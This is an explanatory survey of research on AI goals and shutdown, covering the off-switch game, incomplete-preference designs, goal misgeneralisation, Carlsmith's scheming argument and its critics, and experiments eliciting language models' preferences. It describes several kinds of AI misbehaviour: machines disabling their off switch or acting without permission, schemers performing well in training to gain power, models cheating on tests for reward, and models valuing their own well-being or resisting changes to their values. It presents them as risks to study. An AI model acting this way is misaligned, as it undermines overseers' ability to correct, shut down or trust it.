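Russell proposes a design in which the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but the machine starts out uncertain what they are. It stores a range of possible human utility functions, with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities as it observes what people do. It chooses the action with the highest expected value across the range. If it could never learn more about people's preferences, it could replace the range with a single average and would behave like any other maximiser.

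Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when such a machine would let a person switch it off. A robot is considering an act but doesn't know its value to a human, U. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the human its plan and wait for the human to allow the act or switch the robot off.

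Suppose the hospital's machine is considering a new medication schedule. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the change is worth +10 to the doctors and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20. The doctor on duty knows which. The expected values are:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for the doctor: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the doctor will allow the change if it is good and stop the machine if it is bad. In general, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

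$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\,0)$$

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an act of value U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always decides correctly, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the act might be good and might be bad. The reason is the same as for getting free advice before a decision, which can't make the decision worse on average if the advice is reliable.

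This only works because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the machine off half the time, waiting for it would be worth half of −2, or −1, so the machine would do better to switch itself off.

### When the advantage of asking vanishes

If the machine is certain that the schedule is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by asking. If it is also certain that the doctor sometimes makes mistakes, it should act without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

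An uncertain machine can tolerate some mistakes. Suppose the doctor makes the wrong decision with the same probability whether the change is good or bad. In the original example, waiting is then worth 6 minus 14 times that probability, so it remains the best option until she is wrong about 43% of the time. The more confident the machine is, the fewer mistakes it can tolerate:

| Machine's confidence that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which it stops waiting | What it does instead |
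|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without permission |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without permission |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% | Acts without permission |

People tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with the formula

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, the doctor would allow the good schedule about 73% of the time and the bad one about 12% of the time. Waiting would be worth about 3.4 instead of 6, which is still better than the alternatives.

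For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they also show that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π′(U) measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the value of the act, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and the human is more responsive, and less reason when it has a strong opinion and expects her to disagree. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need for balance. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when the human can err, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

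A machine designed to learn what people want will presumably become less uncertain as it learns, and so have less reason to accept correction. That is fine if it has learned correctly, but if the true utility function was not among those it originally considered possible, it could become confident of something false and treat people's objections as mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the study of such modelling errors to future work. They also warn that a robot with other ways to learn about human preferences might disable its off switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

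Even a perfectly rational human may not be enough if she and the machine know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the machine may then avoid shutdown even though both want the same result. Suppose the machine wants to install an update on a doctor's computer. Only the machine knows whether the update is a finished version or a test version, and only the doctor knows whether her computer is new or old. The four combinations are equally likely, and installing the update has these values:

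| | New computer | Old computer |
|---|---|---|
| Finished version | +6 | +1 |
| Test version | +2 | −5 |

Suppose the machine can ask for permission but can't say which version it has. If it always asks, a doctor with a new computer will agree, because installing is worth 4 to her on average, and one with an old computer will refuse, because installing is worth −2 on average. The average result is 2. If the machine installs finished versions without asking and asks only about test versions, the average result is 2.25. It therefore serves the doctor better by sometimes acting without her permission. Letting the machine say which version it has would help in this case, but the paper finds that measures one would expect to help can make matters worse.

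A machine made more uncertain than the evidence justifies would have more reason to ask, but would be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from. Asking has no penalty in their basic game, but real doctors would soon tire of a machine that asked about everything.

Another assumption of the game is that the robot's goal is to benefit the human. Engineers would still have to build a machine with that goal, and tell it what people's behaviour reveals about their preferences. Researchers can do this in small games with a short list of possible preferences. Russell lists the harder problems that remain, including that people want different things, that some want to hurt others, and that preferences change or could be changed by the machine.

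### Preferences with gaps

Another approach is to make the agent care about its work without caring how long it keeps running. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* sets out what this design has to achieve. People must be able to turn the agent off safely, the agent must neither stop them nor make them do it, and it must pursue its objectives well the rest of the time.

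The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents with ordinary preferences have trouble meeting these demands. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that he assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and that it doesn't care about tampering with its off button in itself, only about the results. Such an agent will tamper with the button whenever it prefers the likely results of doing so. Most agents can achieve more while running, so many of them will want to prevent shutdown.

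Thornley proposes giving up another common assumption, that preferences are complete. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. A woman choosing between careers as a nurse and a musician may have no preference without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for nursing would make her prefer it, but it probably wouldn't. Thornley's agent similarly has no preference between being shut down at one time and being shut down at another, but isn't indifferent between them. It prefers one outcome to another only when both have the same shutdown time.

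Suppose the hospital's machine fills orders for medicine, and the staff may shut it down at noon. It could block the off button, but that would take as long as filling one order.

| | Chance of shutdown at noon | Orders filled if shut down at noon | Orders filled if it runs until midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 6 | 12 |
| Block the button | 1% | 5 | 11 |

A machine that maximised the expected number of orders would block the button, because that gives an average of about 10.9 orders instead of 9. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Leaving the button alone is better whether the shutdown comes at noon or at midnight, so the agent does that.

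This protection depends on tampering reducing the number of orders the machine fills. If cutting the button's wire made the machine faster, it would fill more orders whatever the shutdown time, so it would cut the wire. A machine with gaps in its preferences might also make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. For example, it could exchange six orders and a noon shutdown for twelve orders and a midnight shutdown, then exchange that for five orders and a noon shutdown. It can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down, though designers would have to make sure it follows this policy.

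Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave roughly like this in small simulated worlds. Training reduces an agent's reward when it keeps choosing the same shutdown time, so it learns to vary the time while still doing its task well. It is unknown whether a much more capable agent would behave the same way.

### Many competing drives

Animals function without a single top goal. Muraven, a psychologist, proposes building machines that hold many independent goals at once, as people do, with a mechanism that selects one and suppresses the others.

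People choose between goals partly by how valuable each one is and how likely they are to achieve it. Habit and reminders around them also affect the choice. Suppose the hospital's machine gives restocking a value of 8 and a 50% chance of success, and answering an alarm a value of 5 and a 90% chance. It multiplies these to get 4 and 4.5, so it answers the alarm. The machine would switch goals when it finished one, when it stopped making progress, or when something more important came up. Muraven also wants it to tire of a goal after a while, even if the work is going well, so that it doesn't pursue anything to excess.

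Muraven admits that such a machine would be easily distracted and less efficient, but a badly specified goal would do less damage because it would be one of many. He claims that the machine would be "innately aligned" with people because its goals would be copied from theirs. But the human motives he lists include dominance, gaining control and increasing one's resources, and a machine far more powerful than any person might do a lot of harm with those. He expects any attempt to change a goal after training to cause catastrophic failure. He counts this resistance as a strength, but it would leave the hospital unable to correct a mistake.

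Sarma and Hay propose more specific drives to start with. They suggest that human values consist of mammalian values, human thought, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian values, they draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems that all mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Most of these lie deep in the brain, below the cortex. A machine would use these systems as its first guess about what people value, then refine it by watching people. A better first guess would let the machine learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

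They also hope that a shared foundation makes human conflicts easier to resolve than they look. If one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and the other wants Italian food because she likes noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit both. But some disputes are over things that only one side can have, such as a throne, and the rivals may remain in conflict even if they understand each other's drives perfectly.

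It matters whether the machine would only know about these drives or have them itself. A nurse can recognise a patient's fear without being afraid. A machine that used the seven systems only to understand people would fit easily into Russell's design. If it had the drives itself, it might care for people, but it might also become enraged or put its own copies first. Sarma and Hay seem to mean sometimes one and sometimes the other. They present the idea as an outline, stress that mammalian values are not the same as human values, and set aside disputes among neuroscientists. Programmers can easily give a simulated animal something like hunger or fear, but nobody has described the care system precisely enough to build it into a machine.

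### Mark Waser's moral emotions

Mark Waser (2010), in *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines*, proposes a hierarchy with one unchanging, abstract goal at the top. This goal is meant to be best for everyone, including the machines. Below it, reflex-like sensations and emotions keep the machine's behaviour reasonably good even when the machine is immature, uncertain or malfunctioning.

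*Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (Waser, 2014) proposes a machine whose top goal is to restrain selfishness and make cooperative social life possible. The goal comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of what morality does. The machine would score an act by its effects on things that almost any individual needs, such as survival, self-improvement and community. Its moral emotions could overrule its calculations, as guilt might stop a man from stealing even when he knows he won't get caught. One of these emotions would make it unwilling to be so powerful that it had no equals.

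The machine could not edit its emotions. Waser supports this with Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that invented its own rules of thumb and scored them by their usefulness. One rule quickly earned almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, an early case of reward tampering. The programmers had to put part of the code where the program couldn't change it.

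Waser argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent agent would cooperate because selfish agents eventually face retaliation. Morgan Waser, in *Evaluating Human Drives and Needs for a Safe Motivational System*, similarly argues that a machine would lose too much by betraying its community. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider whether intelligence might make a machine kind because kindness is useful to it, because it has a lasting kind disposition, or because it comes to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that none of these is likely to be enough unless people design the machine to be kind. In particular, a community can't restrain a machine that is too powerful for it to threaten.

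Mark Waser still thinks that cooperation wins in the end, but he wants the emotions because he concedes that a badly designed machine could be selfish for long enough to cause trouble. They would help only if they detected selfishness in unfamiliar situations, and building emotions that do this may be as hard as writing a good utility function. A machine that can't edit its emotions might also build a new machine without them, unless its emotions strongly deterred it from doing that too. And since Waser wants morality to make no distinction between humans and machines, his machine might sometimes decide against people. He has not shown a working version of the design.

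### Copying a brain

As Armstrong suggested, engineers could copy a person's brain instead of specifying a motivational system. A brain emulation would store the brain's structure and state, then calculate what each neuron does next, so nobody would have to understand how the person makes choices.

Bostrom notes that an emulation might keep the motives of the person it was copied from even after being made much more intelligent, but that the copying or enhancement could also corrupt them. Even if the copy were perfect, a kind surgeon might not stay kind if she woke up as software, ran a thousand times faster than her friends, and could make a million copies of herself. She would also want to stay alive, as most people do, so she might not accept an off switch.

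Nobody can yet emulate a human brain on a computer. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone does not show everything that affects how neurons behave.

### Playing a character

The large language models behind modern chatbots learn from human writing, without copying anyone's brain. Such a model stores billions of numbers, none of which is a ranking of outcomes. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, and repeats the process.

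The model first learns to continue almost any kind of text, so it could write the words of a saint or a poisoner. Developers then train it further so that it usually writes as one character, such as a helpful assistant. This character can have goals as a character in a play does, but in a language agent its plans can have real effects. If the assistant is supposed to keep a hospital stocked with insulin, the model will tend to produce the orders that assistant would place.

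This design is already used around the world. Developers can describe the character they want in ordinary language, including how it should respond to correction, which nobody can do with a utility function. But the description does not control the model directly, and an unusual conversation can bring out a different character. Developers also cannot simply look up the model's goals, which is one reason Aaronson could describe ChatGPT's goal in several ways. A model that writes convincingly that it would accept being switched off may only have learned that a helpful assistant would say so.

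## Which goals training tends to produce

Developers can't look up a language model's goals, but they know how they trained it. Training makes some goals more likely than others, so knowing how it works gives some basis for guessing what a model will pursue.

### From predicting text to completing tasks

Before training, the billions of numbers in a language model are random, and it produces gibberish. Developers first train it to predict text that people wrote. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The nurse washed her hands", and after the first four words the model gives "hands" a probability *p* of 0.2. The training program calculates the error

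$$L = -\ln p$$

which is about 1.6 here and would be 0 if the model had been certain of the right word. The program then adjusts every number θ in the model slightly, in whichever direction reduces the error:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. Programmers call this method gradient descent. To predict text well, the model has to learn a lot about what people want. For example, a tenant who wants his deposit back writes a different letter from one who wants to stay friends with his landlord.

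Developers then tune the model towards the character of a helpful assistant, which they may describe in a written "constitution". They also ask people to compare the model's answers, then train it to give more answers like the preferred ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* points out that this feedback would be far too inefficient for teaching a model everything it needs to know, because people would have to judge too many answers. Most of the model's knowledge comes from predicting text.

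Finally, developers reward the model for completing tasks. For example, they might ask it to fix a faulty program and give it a reward of 1 if the fixed program passes a set of tests. Training then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in a successful attempt, including useful steps, irrelevant remarks and any cheating the tests missed. After many such tasks, the model makes plans, checks its work and tries again when something fails. It behaves much as if it wanted the tests to pass, although nobody programmed that goal into it.

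### Reward and acquired goals

The training program uses a number, called the reward, to adjust the model. This makes whatever behaviour earned reward more likely, and many different goals could lead to that behaviour. The model therefore need not have reward itself as its goal. It may never receive the number as input, and there may be no reward at all once people are using the finished model.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives the example of developers who reward a model for collecting gold coins. At least four kinds of model would do well:

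| What the model wants | Why it collects coins during training |
|---|---|
| Gold coins | It wants them for their own sake |
| Something that nearly always comes with gold coins | Pursuing it leads to the coins |
| Reward | Coins bring reward |
| As many paperclips as possible, over all future time | Doing well now may help it gain power later |

Carlsmith calls a model of the last kind a schemer. It understands that it is in training and performs well to gain power for itself or for other AI systems. He compares such a model to a politician who claims to care deeply about a voter's favourite issue.

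### Two goals that agree until something changes

Suppose a hospital trains a robot to fetch insulin from a storeroom. During training, the insulin is always in blue boxes on the top shelf, and the only other item, saline, is always in white boxes on the bottom shelf. The robot gets a reward only when it brings insulin. It might learn to want insulin, blue boxes or whatever is on the top shelf. If the hospital then changes to a supplier that doesn't pack insulin in blue boxes, a robot that wants blue boxes might stop bringing insulin.

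| Box | Robot that wants insulin | Robot that wants blue boxes | Robot that wants the top shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: insulin, blue, top | Fetches | Fetches | Fetches |
| Training: saline, white, bottom | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Later: insulin, white, bottom | Fetches | Leaves | Leaves |
| Later: saline, blue, bottom | Leaves | Fetches | Leaves |

The three robots earn the same reward throughout training, so the reward can't favour one goal over the others. After training, the robot that wants blue boxes navigates as well as before, but it brings saline to a patient who needs insulin.

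Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this kind of failure in trained game-playing agents. They distinguish the intended objective, which developers reward, from the behavioural objective, which the agent appears to pursue. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in new conditions but earns little reward because its behavioural objective differs from the intended one. An agent that loses its competence, for example by running into walls, fails in a different and usually less dangerous way.

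A well-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level, apparently because it had learned to move right.

In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The extra keys were useless, so the agent seemed to be treating key collection as a final goal, though it had been only a means in training.

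The CoinRun failure was easy to reduce. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a later replication, in which spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned the right goal with no reward information from the changed levels. But this agent kept learning in those levels, whereas the original agent first encountered them in the test.

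These agents were small networks trained only on their game. A language model has already learned what a coin is, and people can explain to it why they want one, so CoinRun shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is in today's models. Researchers have since tested language models directly for unintended goals.

### The counting argument

The storeroom robot could also learn more complicated rules. There are eight kinds of box, since each has one of two contents, one of two colours and one of two places. A rule assigns "fetch" or "leave" to each kind, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Only 64 of these fit the two training examples, and only one of the 64 is "fetch insulin and nothing else". If training were equally likely to produce any of the 64, the robot would learn an unintended goal 63 times out of 64.

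According to the counting argument, training will probably produce an unintended goal, because many more goals fit the training data than the intended one. Carlsmith examines a version about schemers, which are models that do well in training as a way to get something else they want in the long run. A schemer could want almost anything, provided that doing well in training is a good way to get it, whereas a model that does well in training for its own sake must want something quite specific, such as gold coins or reward. On this argument, there are many more possible schemers than other models that do well, so training will probably produce a schemer.

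Carlsmith doesn't accept this strict version. He notes that most arrangements of car parts are not a working car, but people can build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. Similarly, someone who prefers Mexican food may eat at the only Mexican restaurant in a town with ten Chinese ones. Training may be much more likely to produce one kind of model, even if there are few models of that kind.

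To show how strongly training could favor some goals over others, Carlsmith supposes that schemers' goals outnumber the alternatives by 2^100 to one. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of remaining goals, about 100 steps would be enough to overcome that advantage, and training a large model may take a million steps.

This calculation shows only that training has enough power to select against schemers, if something directs that power against them. A good schemer would give the same answers in training as an honest model, so rewarding those answers wouldn't separate the two. Carlsmith suggests that a schemer could perform slightly worse because it also has to work out how each answer serves its long-term plan and look for chances to escape. Developers could increase this disadvantage by giving models less time to think. Also, before a model understands that it is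 in training, it has no reason to hide a bad goal, so training can penalise the goal whenever it leads to worse answers.

Carlsmith still gives some weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. Since there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, he thinks the possibility deserves serious consideration until there is a good reason to exclude it. He estimates about a 25% chance that standard training methods would produce a schemer if the model were goal-directed, understood its own situation, and was somewhat more capable than humans.

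### The reply that training does not sample evenly

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that reasoning similar to the counting argument for scheming would "prove" that neural networks can't learn anything except their training examples. They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and about 10^430,096,561 different functions fit the examples. Almost all of them give wrong answers to nearly all the other pairs. If training had been equally likely to produce any of these functions, the network would almost certainly have failed on new problems, but it could solve them.

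Researchers have deliberately trained networks that get nearly every training example right but do no better than guessing on new ones. Bad networks are therefore possible, and they are often quite similar to the good ones, but ordinary gradient descent avoids them.

Belrose and Pope also object that a count depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The storeroom robot has a 1 in 64 chance of learning the intended goal if every rule for the eight kinds of box is equally likely, but a 1 in 3 chance if it always learns a rule about a single feature. Adding one training example, a white box of insulin on the bottom shelf, raises the first chance to only 1 in 32. It raises the second to certainty, because the example rules out both colour and shelf.

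A forum post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates the problem with an old puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle involves a random line across a circle that contains an equilateral triangle with its corners on the edge. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen, so "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the process. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if one draws the line at right angles to a radius through a random point on it, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

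A commenter replied that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of possible goals on almost any way of counting, unless someone deliberately built in a lot of specific information. The post's author answered that perhaps hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs all the time. The commenter's condition is important because training on human writing does build in an enormous amount of such information.

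### What would decide between them

The example of addition refutes the strict counting argument, but it is weaker evidence about scheming. Researchers can test whether a network has learned to add by giving it new sums. This kind of test can't show whether a model is a schemer, because a schemer would also get the new sums right.

Several commenters on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* proposed weighting each goal by its simplicity instead of counting all goals equally. This weighting correctly predicts that networks will learn addition, since the rule for addition is much simpler than a list of arbitrary answers. But it doesn't automatically favour the intended goal. If a capable schemer would do well in training with almost any long-term goal, the simplest goal that fits the data might be one that nobody intended.

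One useful test would be to train many networks on the same ambiguous examples from different random starting points. If training chose evenly among the goals that fit the examples, the networks would end up with many different goals. Langosco and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't. They report consistent behaviour in each experiment when they repeated the training from different starting points. In one maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

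This supports Belrose and Pope's claim that training makes some goals much more likely than others. But the CoinRun agents consistently learned to move right instead of looking for the coin, apparently because moving right was easier to learn. The important question is therefore whether training tends to produce the goals developers intend, and researchers can't answer it by counting. They could investigate by repeating such experiments on models that understand their training, and by measuring whether scheming makes a model slower or less accurate.

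Belrose and Pope also argue that a network may have no separate inner goal to count, because they see goals as descriptions of behaviour. In their example, biologists can't say whether a frog is really trying to catch flies or small black dots. The distinction made little difference to natural selection, because nearly all the dots were flies. They conclude that training, too, only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

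There is good reason not to assume that every network has a hidden goal, such as making paperclips. But a frog will snap at a black dot on a screen and go hungry, whatever we call its goal. A powerful AI system might create new situations for itself, so developers need to know how it will behave outside the ones they expected.

### The comparison with human evolution

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to argue that trained systems will want strange things. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar helped because sugar provides energy. People now satisfy that taste with sucralose, which provides practically no energy, and use contraception to have sex without having children. As the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, such tastes would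 have been very hard to predict from knowing how people evolved.

Developers can't directly give an AI system a desire to help people, so they reward it for outward signs such as expressions of approval. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes what might happen when the system has more power than it had in training. It might drug people to make them express happiness. Or it might have acquired an odd preference that it could best satisfy with something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

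Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but it produced minds that want other things. Langosco and colleagues also use this example, and they give a reason to expect the same from other kinds of training. An agent with limited experience often does better at a difficult goal by pursuing easier goals that usually lead to it. Early humans who wanted food and love probably left more descendants than they would have by trying to calculate how to have as many as possible.

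However, evolution had much less control over human minds than developers have over a model. It could change people's genes, but people learned most of what they knew during their own lives and passed little of it to their children. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay by Pope, compares this to running a learning program for a while and then deleting it. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the numbers that store what a model has learned. Developers can also test a model in unusual situations and train it again, as the CoinRun researchers did with 2% of their levels. Evolution had no similar way to prepare people for contraception, so in this respect training is more like breeding dogs for gentleness than like natural selection.

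Developers, like dog breeders, can correct only the faults they see. Some of the most important situations may never appear in training, because no developer can safely let a model take control of a country to find out what it would do. This problem is the strongest part of the comparison with evolution, and it would remain even if the rest of the comparison failed.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that the comparison is more of an extended metaphor than a testable theory. The criticism is fair, because the comparison doesn't predict how strange a model's goals will be or when they will appear, and it doesn't show that they will be deadly. If nobody can predict a model's goals, we can predict that people won't survive it only if nearly all the goals it might have are fatal, and that claim depends on another counting argument.

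### Learning values along with knowledge

Others argue that the way AI systems learn ties their abilities to particular values. In *orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge argues that specialising saves effort. Many trained systems therefore store responses that worked for the goal they were trained on, instead of working out the consequences of their options each time. Like a memorised route to the airport, these responses may not help with a different goal.

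Millidge limits his claim to agents that could switch goals while running and doesn't deny that developers could design an agent for any goal. His argument applies equally to human values and other goals. If developers trained a system to make paperclips, its abilities would become tied to paperclips in the same way.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that a language model learns human values from the same text as its knowledge, because people usually write things that their readers will find acceptable. A model that has to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will therefore write something like "morally wrong". If someone asks it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will suggest machinery and materials. The paper puts the probability that it will suggest using human flesh at zero. There are far too many possible plans for a model to search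 them all for the one that makes the most paperclips, so it considers only the continuations that seem plausible, and human values help determine which ones do.

This is a good explanation of why language models usually give decent answers. It also suggests that their unintended goals will be less alien than the comparison with evolution implies. The CoinRun agent had to build its goal from pixels, while a language model has concepts such as "patient" and "honest" before reward training starts.

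But a model that predicts text well can also write as a poisoner would. After the words "The hired killer explained that killing innocent people is", a good prediction might be "just a job". A model trained this way learns what many different people value, and developers still have to determine which of those values it acts on. The paper claims that language models absorb people's values from text but not their desire for power, because that desire evolved through competition for resources, while developers select models for usefulness. That may remove one source of ambition, but human writing is full of ambitious people, and a model could learn to imitate them.

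The argument also applies better to training a model to predict text than to training it with rewards for completing tasks. The paper warns that strong pressure to maximise one measure leads to reward gaming. Suppose a model cheats on one programming task in 1,000 and honestly attempts the rest. Cheating always passes the tests, while honest attempts pass 10% of the time. If developers repeatedly train the model to imitate its own successful attempts, the ratio of cheating to honest attempts grows tenfold in each round. The model cheats on about half the tasks after three rounds and about 91% after four. Real training is more gradual, but it can still make a very unlikely behaviour common if that behaviour earns more reward.

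Developers often limit such changes by penalising a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. A strong enough penalty would preserve the decent habits it learned from text, but it would also prevent the model from learning much from the tasks. Better tests would reduce the reward for cheating if the developers anticipated how the model might cheat.

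## What experiments show about the goals of language models

Researchers study the goals of language models in two main ways. They ask a model to choose between outcomes and look for a pattern in its answers, or they train it to do something new and check what else about it changes. Neither method proves that a model pursues any goal for its own sake.

### Choosing between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

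They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce these choices. In their version, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a parrot has a mean utility of 1.0 and a goldfish 0.4, and their variances add up to 1. Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so the model should choose the parrot 73% of the time.

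No utility function fits a model's choices well if they often form cycles, as when the model prefers a parrot to a goldfish, a goldfish to a hamster, and a hamster to a parrot. A model that chose by tossing a coin would have a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, while the largest models had cycles in fewer than 1%. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, tended to have fewer cycles, and the fitted utilities tended to predict their choices better.

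More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much the same text. Some of the increase in similarity may only be due to the models answering more carefully, since two people with identical tastes will seem to disagree if they answer carelessly. Even so, the result counts against the claim that training is equally likely to produce any goal, though it doesn't show that other goals are impossible.

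Some of the preferences were disturbing. To find out how models trade one thing for another, the researchers fitted the curve a ln N + b to the utility each model assigned to saving N lives in a given country. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

These exchange rates can look more extreme than the choices behind them. Suppose that a is 0.3 for both countries and b is 0.69 higher for Japan. One Japanese life is then worth about ten American lives (e^(0.69/0.3)). But if the variances add up to 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only about 75% of the time. The exchange rate is high mainly because the model in this example barely responds to the number of lives, which could be a failure to give the numbers enough weight.

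More capable models were more averse to gaining power by force. They were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, as goal-content integrity would predict. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that current models actively resist having their values changed.

### Whether the preferences are stable

Changing the task can change a model's choice a lot, while rewording the question usually makes little difference. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) told five models that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and had to choose between two options to complete it. The researchers also asked the same questions without a task.

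In one experiment, language models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes". Rewording the question significantly changed the choices of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in 10% of tests, while changing the task did so in 37%.

In a second experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes involving lives, money, animals, world events and AI systems. Their rankings were broadly similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was about 2.5 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them when writing a news article.

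A model might be changing its preferences or only guessing what a teacher or a newspaper editor wants to read. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate these explanations. In either case, a developer who tested a model with bare questions could be wrong about what it would choose at work.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested coherence in another way. The researchers took 100 outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. For example, a drug that relieves pain for a day might be changed to relieve it for only an hour, or permanently. They asked models to choose between each of the seven versions and 30 other outcomes. A model that chooses the drug over a holiday should be at least as likely to choose a better drug over the same holiday. The table shows how often three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family passed this test for all seven versions.

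| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better with time to reason, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle one. The test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure, but it can also be too easy, since a model that always chose the drug, however weak the drug was, would pass. Still, a utility function that fits a fixed list of choices may not predict new ones, which weakens the case that values become more coherent with scale.

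Forcing a model to choose may create some of the preferences that experiments find. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked what they preferred. They gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Some may have been indifferent, and some may have learned not to take sides. Others may have had real gaps in their preferences, like the woman choosing between nursing and music.

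### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

A final goal should influence what an agent does as well as what it says it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues found some sign of this when they asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

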